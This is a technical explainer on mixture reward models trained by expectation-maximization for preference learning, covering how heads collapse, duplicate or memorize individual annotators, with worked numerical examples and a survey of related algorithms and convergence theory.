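# Component collapse and degenerate solutions in neural mixture reward models

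## What is a mixture reward model, and how does EM train it?

A reward model is a function that scores responses, giving higher scores to those people like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human judgments and then train a language model to produce responses that score well. They usually fit a single reward model to everyone's judgments together. This pooled model does well enough when annotators disagree only by accident. When they disagree because they like different things, it settles near the population average, on which a small group has little influence. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a pooled model on comparisons from two simulated groups with different tastes and varied the groups' sizes. When the groups were equal, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When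 one group was ten times as large as the other, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

A mixture reward model has K reward functions and assumes that each annotator follows one of them. Each function is a head, which can be a small output layer on a shared network or a separate network. A type is a group of annotators who share a reward function, and each head is meant to recover one type. The data do not identify each annotator's type, so training has to infer the types and the reward functions together, usually with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. With neural heads, training can end without recovering any of the types.

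### From one comparison to a mixture

Most preference data consist of pairwise comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks one. Write $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the other. The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference in reward into a probability of that choice:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

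Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of about 1.4 gives 0.8. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry's formal treatment in 1952. They note that the data determine the rewards only up to an additive constant, since only the difference enters the formula. In a reward model, both responses answer the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant, which matters when comparing the rewards of two heads.

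Now take annotator $i$, who has made $m_i$ comparisons, and let $p_{ijk}$ be the Bradley–Terry probability that head $k$ gives to the annotator's $j$-th choice. If the annotator follows head $k$, the probability of all the choices together is the product $L_{ik} = \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{ijk}$. The model does not know which head applies, so it averages over them:

$$P(\text{choices of } i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{ijk}.$$

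Here $w_k$ is the mixture weight of head $k$, the share of the population that the model attributes to it. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Training adjusts the weights and rewards to maximize the sum of $\log P$ over all annotators.

The product is inside the sum because the model assumes that a person keeps the same type across comparisons. This is called annotator-level assignment, and it needs a record of who made which comparison. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives linking two comparisons by the same person as an example of minimal annotator information. If the sum is inside the product instead, the model draws a head separately for each comparison. This is comparison-level assignment, which works on anonymous data.

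Fang and colleagues describe classical Bradley–Terry mixtures, which have one number for each item and no neural network, as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

### One round of EM

The logarithm of a sum ties all the heads together, which makes direct maximization awkward. EM works on a lower bound instead. Split annotator $i$'s membership among the heads in any proportions $q_{i1}, \dots, q_{iK}$ that sum to one. Jensen's inequality then gives

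$$\log \sum_k w_k L_{ik} \;\ge\; \sum_k q_{ik} \log \frac{w_k L_{ik}}{q_{ik}}.$$

The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the mismatch between two distributions) from the chosen split to the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. It closes exactly when the split equals that posterior:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{w_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{l} w_l L_{il}}.$$

This number is the responsibility of head $k$ for annotator $i$, and the E-step consists of computing it for every annotator and head.

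The M-step holds the responsibilities fixed and raises the bound by changing everything else, which means maximizing

$$\sum_i \sum_k \gamma_{ik} \Big[ \log w_k + \sum_j \log p_{ijk} \Big].$$

The weights and rewards now appear in separate terms, so the M-step can optimize them separately. The best new weight for head $k$ is its average responsibility over the annotators. The M-step also refits each head's Bradley–Terry model to the whole dataset, weighting annotator $i$'s comparisons by $\gamma_{ik}$. The bound equaled the log-likelihood before the M-step, and the M-step cannot lower the bound, so a full round never lowers the likelihood. Neal and Hinton's *A View of the EM Algorithm* describes both steps as maximizing the same function, which resembles a negative free energy.

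The derivation implicitly assumes that prompts reach annotators independently of their type. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) states this assumption explicitly. Under it, the probability of the prompts cancels from the responsibility. If doctors mostly saw medical prompts, the prompts alone would be evidence of type, and the formula above would leave that evidence out.

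For example, suppose there are two heads, A and B, with equal weights, and an annotator has made three choices. Head A assigns these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while head B assigns each a probability of 0.5.

- The likelihoods are 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336 under A and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 under B.
- The responsibility of A is 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.125) = 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for B.
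- Suppose another annotator's choices have likelihoods 0.06 under A and 0.125 under B, so that A's responsibility there is 0.32. With only these two people in the data, the new weight of A is the average, 0.53.

Refitting the heads uses the same numbers. The derivative of $\log \sigma(t)$ is $1 - \sigma(t)$, so a choice with probability $p$ pushes a head's reward difference upward with force $\gamma(1-p)$. For the first annotator's three choices, the force is about 0.15, 0.22 and 0.29 on head A, and 0.14 each on head B. Head B has only about a quarter of the responsibility but still moves toward this annotator, because it gives the choices lower probability, which makes $1-p$ larger.

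Hard assignment would have assigned the annotator entirely to A. Comparison-level assignment would have produced three responsibilities for A, one per choice: 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55. All three are below 0.73 because only the product pools the evidence across a person's choices. Nine choices in the same pattern would raise A's responsibility to 0.95, and thirty would raise it above 0.9999, making soft assignment almost the same as hard assignment.

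### What changes when the heads are neural networks

If rewards are linear in known features, each head's refit is a weighted logistic regression. That problem is concave, so any optimizer that runs long enough finds the best objective value for the current responsibilities. A neural head has no such guarantee. Many settings of its parameters fit the weighted data about equally well but differ on new prompts, and the one training reaches depends on the head's initialization. A large enough network can also fit a few annotators' labels almost perfectly, including their mistakes.

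In practice, training usually stops the M-step before it converges. Chidambaram and colleagues, for example, train Mistral 7B for five rounds of EM with one epoch in each. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (2024), a tutorial on a related family of networks, gives the standard result that EM with incomplete E-steps or M-steps still improves the objective as long as each step moves it in the right direction. A noisy step on a small batch may move it in the wrong direction, so for most neural training the guarantee holds only approximately.

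Taken to its limit, the partial M-step is one gradient step, and EM then coincides with ordinary gradient training. Differentiating the mixture log-likelihood of annotator $i$ with respect to the parameters $\theta_k$ of a separate head gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_k} \log \sum_l w_l L_{il} = \frac{w_k \nabla_{\theta_k} L_{ik}}{\sum_l w_l L_{il}} = \gamma_{ik}\, \nabla_{\theta_k} \log L_{ik},$$

which is the gradient that the M-step uses. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, identifies this as Fisher's identity from the classical EM literature, and *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) relies on the same equivalence to analyze a gradient version of EM. In practice this means that dropping EM and training the mixture loss with a standard optimizer is no escape from EM's troubles. The responsibilities are still there, inside the gradient,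 and a head with responsibility near zero still receives almost no training signal.

The M-step splits into K independent training jobs when the components have separate parameters, but not when they are small heads on a shared backbone, because each head's gradient passes through the backbone and changes the features that the other heads use. The head with the most responsibility then has the most influence on those features. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this coupling by training the shared encoder beforehand, without any preference labels, and freezing it.

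### The main algorithms

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues) uses hard assignment of whole annotators. It starts from pretrained reward models, one per presumed type. The E-step assigns each annotator to the head with the largest product $L_{ik}$. This rule has no mixture weight, so it does not favor heads with more annotators. The M-step retrains each head on its assigned annotators. In their larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators, split evenly between two preference profiles, and the base model was Tulu2-7B. After the fourth iteration, every annotator was in the right cluster. This is direct evidence that EM can work on neural reward models, but the conditions were favorable, with two groups of equal size and the correct number of heads. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) also assigns individuals to heads on a shared representation.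 Its hard objective is the sum over annotators of the best log-likelihood under any head.

Two further methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ as the reward, where $\pi$ is the model being trained (the policy), $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed starting model and $\beta$ sets the scale. Because a policy defines a reward in this way, it can serve as a head.

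EM-DPO, from Chidambaram and colleagues, follows the derivation above almost line by line. It uses soft assignment, computes responsibilities for each annotator, and averages them to get the mixture weights. It then trains each of the K policies by DPO, weighting every comparison by the annotator's responsibility. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens using a mixture of policies in general to moving from a single-winner election to a multi-winner one.

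Papers disagree about how much soft assignment gains over hard clustering. Chidambaram and colleagues claim it has better theoretical guarantees, while *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that EM adds significant complexity and lacks guarantees. These claims concern different properties. With exact steps, EM guarantees that the likelihood never falls, but not that it will recover the true types. Chidambaram and colleagues list sensitivity to initialization and convergence to saddle points among its limitations. Kim and colleagues prove a similar property for a nearly hard scheme, so steady improvement is not unique to soft assignment.

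*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) introduced two methods that softly assign individual comparisons to mixture components. Mix-DPO uses the same mixture weights for every prompt. In MoE-DPO, a small gating network predicts the weights from the prompt and learns to match them to the responsibilities. Each weight then describes a share of a prompt's comparisons rather than a share of people. *MiCRo* (2025) also uses prompt-dependent weights, with reward functions as heads. *PrefMoE* (2026) routes among experts inside a reward model and uses a penalty to balance their use.

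Bohne and colleagues tested Mix-DPO on GPT-2 with preferences for sentiment, informativeness and grammar in film reviews. The three weights started at one third, and the heads' average responsibilities ended near 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. The researchers interpret this as specialization, though the responsibilities alone show it only faintly. As the hand calculation showed, one comparison carries little evidence about its source, so comparison-level responsibilities tend to stay near the weights. The heads' outputs differ more clearly, with one scoring 0.72 on sentiment and the others 0.62 and 0.63.

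| Algorithm | Authors | Unit and kind of assignment | Heads | Mixture weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Chakraborty and colleagues | Annotator, hard | Reward models | Absent from the E-step |
| EM-DPO | Chidambaram and colleagues | Annotator, soft | Policies | Average responsibility |
| Mix-DPO | Bohne and colleagues | Comparison, soft | Policies | Same for all prompts |
| MoE-DPO | Bohne and colleagues | Comparison, soft | Policies | Predicted from the prompt |
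| PREC | Kim and colleagues | Annotator, nearly hard | Reward layers on a frozen encoder | Fixed in advance |

PREC, the robotics method, learns from good-or-bad labels on single trajectories instead of pairs, but its E-step is otherwise standard. Its results also support inferring types and rewards jointly. Kim and colleagues compared it with methods that summarize each user separately and cluster afterwards, using 30 simulated users, 50 labels per user and five clusters. PREC had a silhouette score of 0.54, compared with 0.27 for the best two-stage method. The score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how cleanly clusters separate. Fifty labels are too few to determine one person's preferences, and pooling similar people partly compensates for this.

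### Four ways to end with a useless mixture

Any of these algorithms can stop at a solution that has K heads and an acceptable training loss but does not represent the types. Four forms of this failure recur.

- An absorbing head ends with nearly all the mixture weight and leaves the other heads unused.
- Duplicate heads all keep weight but give nearly the same rewards, so the mixture acts as a pooled model.
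- A memorizing head fits the training labels of one or a few annotators, noise included, and does not predict their new choices.
- Unstable types change from one training run to the next by more than a relabeling, which is a mere renumbering of the heads.

An absorbing head is a failure only if the data contain distinct types, because a mixture should use only one head when all the annotators agree. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026), which concerns neural mixtures that predict future trajectories, includes this condition when it defines component collapse as few components receiving meaningful responsibility "despite the data containing separated predictive branches".

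Some of these failures are tolerable if the model is used only for prediction. Duplicate heads, for example, predict about as well as the pooled model they resemble. The failures do damage when a later step treats each head as a group of people. PREC trains one policy per cluster so that a manufacturer of exoskeletons, for instance, has only a few policies to validate. A duplicate head wastes one of those policies, and a memorizing head produces a policy fitted to someone's labeling errors. If the types are unstable, retraining on the same data can move a user to a policy that behaves differently, even though the user's preferences haven't changed.

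Collapse can do even more harm when the policy is trained to protect the worst-off type. At each step, MaxMin-RLHF finds the head with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and trains the policy to raise that reward. If that head is unused, the policy is trained toward a reward that represents no one's preferences. If the heads are duplicates, the minimum is the pooled reward, so the minority gets no more protection than it would from a single reward model. Even when the heads are healthy, Bradley–Terry comparisons don't determine the constant term in each head's reward, so which head is lowest can depend on an arbitrary offset unless something else in the pipeline sets a common scale.

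EM-DPO's later stage minimizes the largest regret across types, where a type's regret is its loss relative to the policy trained for it. Each regret is a difference within one head, so the offset cancels. But regret is now measured against a learned policy, and Chidambaram and colleagues assume at this stage that EM-DPO has identified the groups correctly. On simulated survey respondents from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, their method cut the largest regret to 1.73, from 3.18 for a single DPO model. Those regrets are for four learned groups, so they apply to Mexican or Pakistani respondents only to the extent that the heads recovered the national groups.

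## Why can one head absorb all the data?

Collapse follows from the responsibility formula, so it can happen even with good data and correct code. With two heads, a reader can check most of the derivation by hand.

### Identical heads stay identical

Suppose all K heads give the same rewards. Each annotator then has the same likelihood $L_i$ under every head, and the likelihood cancels from the responsibility:

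$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{w_k L_i}{\sum_l w_l L_i} = w_k.$$

When the heads are identical, the E-step returns the mixture weights unchanged. In the M-step, head $k$ receives the gradient $w_k \sum_i \nabla \log L_i$, so all heads move in the same direction, toward the pooled model. If the weights are equal, the heads also move equally far and remain identical. At the pooled model, every head's gradient is zero whatever the weights, so training stops with duplicate heads. The weights don't affect the likelihood there, because an average of identical predictions is the same under any weights. Noise can therefore move the weights to any values, including ones that give one head nearly all the weight.

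Published methods do start at this point. The printed EM-DPO algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues begins with K copies of one fine-tuned model, each with weight 1/K. An exact copy of the starting model gives every response a DPO reward of zero and every choice a probability of 0.5, so all responsibilities are 1/K. If followed exactly, with the same batches for every copy, the algorithm would train K copies of a pooled model. Chidambaram and colleagues mention among their limitations that they actually initialize from a k-means clustering, which breaks the tie. Bohne and colleagues also start one version of Mix-DPO from three copies of the same GPT-2 with equal weights. Their main results give scores for individual heads only for the other version, where the heads share a network, so they don't show whether the three copies separated.

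In practice, dropout, a different data order for each head, or randomly initialized output layers make the heads slightly different. Those differences can grow to reflect the types or in ways unrelated to them.

### A small lead compounds

Suppose two heads have equal weights and each annotator has made 20 comparisons. Head A assigns every observed choice a probability of 0.55, and head B assigns it 0.50. Over 20 comparisons, the odds in favor of A grow to $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$, so A's responsibility for each annotator is 0.87. The M-step then sets A's weight to 0.87. Even if neither head has changed, the next E-step multiplies the odds by 6.7 again, and A's responsibility rises to 0.98.

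A's responsibility depends heavily on how the E-step assigns the data:

| E-step | Soft, by annotator | Soft, by comparison | Hard, by annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 20 | above 0.9999 | 0.87 | 1 |

Comparison-level assignment needs 20 rounds to get as far as annotator-level assignment gets in one. Pooling each annotator's choices makes it possible to detect types but also speeds up the collapse.

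Meanwhile, the heads are learning, and the responsibilities scale their gradients. Each choice contributes a gradient of size $\gamma(1-p)$, which after the first E-step is 0.39 for A and 0.065 for B, a ratio of six. After the second E-step, the ratio is about forty if the probabilities are unchanged. A therefore improves faster, which raises its likelihoods further.

This slowdown depends on stopping the M-step early. Multiplying B's objective by 0.02 doesn't move its maximum, so if B has the same small responsibility for every annotator, a complete refit still takes it to the pooled model. A reaches the same model, which leaves two duplicate heads with very unequal weights. Adaptive optimizers also weaken the slowdown. AdamW, which both Bohne and colleagues and *MiCRo* use, divides each gradient by its recent size and so cancels much of a constant shrinkage. It can't do this for a shared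 backbone, because the gradients from all heads are added together before AdamW rescales them.

A lead is fatal only if it holds for nearly everyone. Suppose B's weight has fallen to a small value $\epsilon$. The next M-step changes it to approximately

$$\epsilon \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L_{iB}}{L_{iA}},$$

where $n$ is the number of annotators. B recovers if the average likelihood ratio is above 1. Say that B is worse for 90% of annotators, with a ratio of 1/6.7 as before, but for the other 10% it gives each choice 0.58 where A gives 0.50. Their ratio is $1.16^{20} \approx 19$, the average is about 2.1, and B's weight doubles each round. So a head that fits a minority well can survive a very small weight. The dangerous period comes before the heads have specialized, when they differ mainly in how well they have learned what everyone agrees on, such as a preference for coherent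 answers. A head that is ahead on that is ahead for all annotators at once.

The way a model parameterizes its mixture weights can widen one head's lead. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyzes a mixture of fixed policies whose weights come from a softmax over learned scores, trained by policy gradient to maximize reward. In the limit, every policy with less than the maximum reward loses all its weight. Among policies tied for the maximum, the ratio of a larger initial weight to a smaller one keeps growing during training, even though the policies earn the same reward.

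That result concerns reward maximization, but the same algebra applies to a mixture likelihood. Let $A_k$ be the average, over annotators, of head $k$'s likelihood divided by the mixture's. Gradient ascent changes the score of head $k$ at the rate $w_k(A_k - 1)$. If two heads have the same $A$ above 1, the gap between their scores grows at the rate $(w_1 - w_2)(A - 1)$, so the larger head gains weight relative to the smaller one. An EM update multiplies both weights by $A$, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Gradient training of softmax weights therefore favors an early leader slightly more than EM with averaged responsibilities does. The effect fades as the weaker heads disappear, because $A$ then falls to 1.

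### A head with zero weight gets no training

If B's weight is exactly zero, its responsibility is zero for every annotator. Its next weight and its gradient are then also zero, and all three stay at zero in every later round.

Under soft assignment, B's weight never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, because the logistic function gives every choice a positive probability. In the example, the weight shrinks by a factor of 6.7 per round, and 32-bit numbers would round it to zero after about 50 rounds. In practice, it becomes too small to recover much sooner. Even if B became useful and its weight doubled every round, it would need about 19 rounds to climb from one in a million to one half, and EM-DPO's runs on Mistral 7B had five rounds.

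Hard assignment can empty a head in a single E-step. In the example, A is better for every annotator, even if only slightly, so it receives all of them and B receives no data. If the E-step includes the mixture weight, B will never receive data again. If the heads are identical, the result depends on how the software breaks ties, and a routine that returns the first maximum assigns every annotator to the first head.

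MaxMin-RLHF leaves the weight out of its E-step, which makes the trap less severe. B is still frozen, but it regains any annotator whose choices become less likely under A than under B. If B gives every choice a probability of 0.5, it can regain annotators whom the pooled model predicts worse than chance. These would probably include the small group in the ten-to-one experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues.

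### When does separating the heads raise the likelihood?

Suppose two heads with equal weights start at the pooled reward $r$ and move apart, to $r + \epsilon d$ and $r - \epsilon d$, where $d$ is any function of the prompt and response and $\epsilon$ is small. For annotator $i$'s comparison $j$, let $P_{ij}$ be the pooled model's probability that the annotator picks the first response. The residual $e_{ij}$ is $1 - P_{ij}$ if the annotator picks the first response and $-P_{ij}$ otherwise. Let $u_{ij}$ be the value of $d$ for the first response minus its value for the second.

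To second order, the log-likelihood of the annotator's choices under the first head is

$$\log L_i(\epsilon) \approx \log L_i(0) + \epsilon a_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 b_i, \qquad a_i = \sum_j e_{ij}u_{ij}, \quad b_i = \sum_j P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})u_{ij}^2.$$

The second head has the same expression with $-\epsilon$. Averaging the two likelihoods cancels the first-order terms:

$$\log \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L_i(\epsilon) + L_i(-\epsilon)\big] \approx \log L_i(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\,(a_i^2 - b_i).$$

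The term $b_i$ is the cost of moving both heads away from the pooled fit, and $a_i^2$ is the benefit of letting each annotator side with one of them. Squaring $a_i$ produces a term $e_{ij}^2u_{ij}^2$ for each comparison and a cross term for each pair of comparisons. Now assume that the pooled model is calibrated, meaning that $P_{ij}$ equals the share of the population that picks the first response. The expected value of $e_{ij}^2$ is then $P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})$, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so the single-comparison terms cancel $b_i$ exactly. Only the pairs remain:

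$$\text{expected gain} \approx \epsilon^2 \sum_i \sum_{j<j'} u_{ij}\,u_{ij'}\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_{ij}, e_{ij'}).$$

Separating the heads pays if people who surprise the pooled model on one comparison tend to surprise it in a related way on another.

Suppose half the annotators pick the first response with probability 0.8 on every comparison and the other half with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.5 and the covariance is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. With $u = 1$ throughout, an annotator with two comparisons contributes $0.09\epsilon^2$, while one with 20 comparisons has 190 pairs and contributes $17\epsilon^2$. If the second group makes up only 10% of annotators, the covariance falls to 0.032, and the effect separating the heads is about a third as strong as with equal-sized groups.

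An annotator who made only one comparison has no pairs of comparisons, so the gain is zero. The likelihood is then flat in this direction at the pooled solution, and adding more annotators does not change that. Comparison-level assignment has the same problem even when each person has made hundreds of comparisons, because the likelihood treats every comparison as if it came from a different annotator.

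An experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues comes close to testing this on language models. They simulated three personalities choosing between phrases, with population shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. The second personality had exactly the opposite tastes to the first, and each user supplied a single comparison. For each personality the researchers reported the best policy in the ensemble:

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
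|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO model | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, one comparison per user | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Separate DPO with true labels | 76% | 77% | 71% |

The mixture predicted choices about as well as the single model. By design, binary comparisons in this data could not identify the types, so a better optimizer would not have helped. When each user picked one of three responses instead, EM-DPO reached 58% for both of the opposed personalities, still far below the models trained with true labels.

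When the gain is positive, gradient ascent multiplies a small separation between heads by a roughly constant factor at each step. Heads that start nearly identical therefore separate slowly at first and can still be nearly identical when a short training run ends. For linear heads on frozen features, the best direction of separation is the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from each annotator's gradients under the pooled model, which a developer could compute before training any mixture.

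The covariance shows that people differ consistently, but the difference may be of no interest. For example, an annotator who tends to pick whichever response appears first also produces correlated residuals, and the heads may separate according to that habit.

The pooled model's calibration also affects whether the heads separate. If the model has overfitted its training labels, its residuals are too small, which makes the single-comparison terms negative and keeps the heads together. If it is badly miscalibrated in the other direction, with larger residuals than its probabilities imply, separating the heads can improve the fit even with one comparison per person. The separation then corrects the pooled model's poor fit and need not reflect distinct types.

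This may be how comparison-level mixtures separate. *MiCRo*, which assigns comparisons rather than people, trained ten linear heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model, and some differed greatly. One matched the clarity labels of the RPR test set 100% of the time and the humor labels 35% of the time. Another scored 28% on clarity and 95% on humor. A single linear head on frozen features is hard to calibrate on labels that conflict this much, so adding heads with prompt-dependent weights can improve the fit.

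*MiCRo* also has a theorem stating that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when subgroups differ. The proof uses only the fact that the model gives one probability per comparison without knowing the annotator's subgroup. A comparison-level mixture does the same, so the same lower bound applies to it. The theorem therefore shows the value of knowing the annotator's subgroup, but it does not guarantee that multiple heads will reduce this error or establish whether the training loss will separate them.

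### Convergence theory for simpler mixtures

Statisticians have proved far more about EM for Gaussian mixtures and mixed regressions than anyone has for reward models. The results for two components are encouraging. In *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*, Xu, Hsu and Maleki (2016) studied two equally weighted Gaussians with a known covariance and unlimited data. They showed that EM converges to the true centers from almost every starting point, however close together those centers are. It fails only when the line between the initial centers is exactly perpendicular to the line between the true ones. Both estimates then converge to the midpoint of the true centers, which is the pooled solution.

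With probability one, a random start is not exactly perpendicular, but in many dimensions it is usually close. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. Xu and colleagues prove convergence at a geometric rate that depends on the start, so a nearly perpendicular start eventually converges but may take many rounds.

Mixed regressions are closer to reward models, since each component maps features to an outcome. *Estimating the Coefficients of a Mixture of Two Linear Regressions* (Klusowski, Yang and Brinda, 2018) considers two groups with opposite coefficients, $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. When the signal is strong and the starting guess has a cosine above 0.85 with $\theta^*$, EM converges to $\theta^*$. For some guesses that point only loosely toward $\theta^*$, an EM step moves the estimate farther from it, although Klusowski and colleagues note that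 this doesn't prove the whole run fails. The merged solution, with both coefficients at zero, is a local minimum of the likelihood, so any small separation improves the fit.

Separating two groups improves the fit of a Gaussian mixture even when each data point is a single observation. This isn't true of a preference mixture, because its outcomes are binary. In a regression with known noise, merging two groups leaves residuals larger than the noise can explain, so single observations are enough to detect that the pooled model is wrong. The probability of a binary choice fixes its variance, so a calibrated pooled model leaves no excess variance to detect. Results for Gaussian mixtures are therefore too optimistic when applied to preference data with few comparisons per person.

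With three or more components, even Gaussian mixtures can have bad local maxima. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) disproved a conjecture that equally weighted, well-separated mixtures have none when data are unlimited. In its example, two true centers are fairly close together and a third is far away. One fitted center settles between the first two, and the other two fitted centers both settle on the third true center. To fix this, a fitted center would have to cross the empty region, but every small step in that direction lowers the likelihood. The equivalent for preferences would be one head averaging two similar types while two duplicate heads both fit a third.

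Jin and colleagues then studied how often EM converges to a poor solution. They constructed mixtures with clusters inside clusters and drew the initial centers at random from the data. EM succeeds only if every cluster at every level receives a suitable number of centers, and the probability of failure is at least $1 - e^{-cM}$ for $M$ components and some constant $c$. The number of restarts needed therefore grows exponentially with $M$. A gradient version of EM fails in the same way. It almost surely avoids strict saddle points, where the likelihood curves upward in some direction, so its failures must come from bad local maxima. There is no obvious reason why a mixture of neural heads trained by gradient descent would avoid this problem.

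The theorem shows that the likelihood at these maxima can be arbitrarily worse than the best, because Gaussian centers can lie arbitrarily far apart, but this part does not carry over to reward heads. A reward head that has converged on its assigned data fits that data at least as well as equal rewards for all responses would, so its average loss is at most 0.69 nats per comparison.

The constructed mixtures are worst cases, but EM also fails in simulations on more ordinary ones. Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2018), in *On the Behavior of the Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Mixture Models*, drew Gaussian centers at random in one to four dimensions, sampled 30,000 points and ran EM from 1,000 starts. They report that plain EM "fails dramatically especially for larger values of K", the number of components. They also tried a variant that penalizes solutions whose centers don't average to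 the mean of the data. It found the true centers in 86–91% of runs with three components and in 2–10% with fifteen.

Logistic experts are the models in this literature most similar to Bradley–Terry heads, because a linear reward makes each comparison a logistic regression. *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM* (Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi, 2024) proves that EM for a broad class of mixtures of experts is a form of projected mirror descent with a step size of one. Mirror descent is gradient descent with a different measure of distance, in this case the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, so EM limits changes in the model's predictions rather than its parameters.

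Fruytier and colleagues show that, under regularity conditions, EM's steps shrink toward zero, so EM approaches a stationary point. The pooled solution is also a stationary point, so this result does not rule out collapse. They also prove that EM converges to the true parameters if it starts in a region that contains them and where the loss is convex in a suitable average sense. In their synthetic experiments, EM needed fewer iterations than gradient descent, but all runs started near the true parameters, so the experiments provide little evidence about collapse.

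### Expert collapse and unused hypotheses

Large language models often contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. An expert that receives more tokens early on improves faster, so the router sends it still more. This is the same compounding lead as before, and Fruytier and colleagues cite earlier remarks that such competition between experts can lead to local minima.

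The analogy is limited because a router uses only the input, while an E-step also uses the annotator's choice of response. If a neglected head still has non-negligible weight and predicts an annotator's choices better than the dominant head does, the E-step immediately shifts responsibility toward it, whereas a router has to learn this shift through gradient updates.

*PrefMoE* illustrates the difference in a reward model. It averages its four experts' rewards and puts the average into one Bradley–Terry formula, so each expert receives the same prediction error, scaled by its gate weight. Training therefore doesn't favor the expert that best predicts a particular annotator. Two annotators who disagree about a pair of trajectories get the same gate weights and predicted probability, so the experts can specialize in kinds of trajectory but not in annotators. *PrefMoE*'s ablations vary the number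 of experts, the label noise and the number of annotators but keep the load-balancing penalty, so they don't show how often experts would collapse without it.

Multiple choice learning is a closer match to hard assignment. A network makes several predictions for each input, called hypotheses, and training updates only the best one. A hypothesis that is never the best stays where it was initialized, which in regression may be too far from every target for it ever to be selected. A reward head with small initial weights, however, predicts about 0.5 for everything, so it can still become the best head for annotators whom the other heads predict badly.

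### How often do mixture reward models collapse?

No published study appears to have measured how often one head absorbs all the data. Doing so would take many training runs on the same preference data, with a record of each head's weight and of how similar the heads' rewards are. Existing papers mostly report accuracy, policy scores or a single successful run. *PrefMoE* repeats its experiments with five seeds but measures policy returns and task success, which can be high even when an expert is idle.

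*MiCRo* probably provides the most detailed published evidence, reporting each head's accuracy on each attribute. It trained five heads on the HelpSteer2 dataset. Three are within three percentage points of each other on all five attributes. The other two resemble each other, and are more accurate than the first three on verbosity and complexity but less accurate on helpfulness. The five heads thus learned roughly two patterns of preference. The ten heads trained on RPR also include near-duplicates, such as a pair that differs by less than eight points on each of the nine attributes.

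This happened with a regularizer that pushes the weights toward equality. HelpSteer2's attributes overlap, so the data may contain only two patterns worth separating. If so, the extra heads are harmless. *MiCRo* reports that redundant heads tend to receive low weights and that accuracy stays stable as K grows. It suggests merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data.

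## When do heads memorize individual annotators?

A memorizing head fits one person's accidental choices as if they were preferences. Every preference dataset contains such choices: annotators misread responses, click the wrong button or pick at random when two responses seem equally good. EM does not check whether a head that fits these choices also predicts new comparisons.

### How an assignment confirms itself

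Suppose an annotator made five choices by flipping a coin. Head A starts with slightly more responsibility for this annotator than head B, so the M-step fits A more closely to the five choices. Eventually A gives each choice a probability of 0.99, while B still gives 0.5. The E-step then evaluates both heads on the same five choices. The odds in favor of A are $(0.99/0.5)^5 \approx 30$, so with equal mixture weights A's responsibility is 0.97. The next M-step trains A on these choices with weight 0.97 and B with weight 0.03, which reinforces the assignment. The annotator is assigned to A with near certainty even though the labels contain no information about the annotator's type.

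Five new choices from the same annotator would expose the error. If A predicted three correctly and two incorrectly, the odds would be $0.99^3 \times 0.01^2 / 0.5^5 \approx 0.003$, and A's responsibility would also be about 0.003.

Heads can also memorize all the annotators at once. If each head can fit all the annotators initially assigned to it, each annotator's choices become most likely under that head. The E-step then returns the initial assignment, even if it was random, and the training loss is close to zero.

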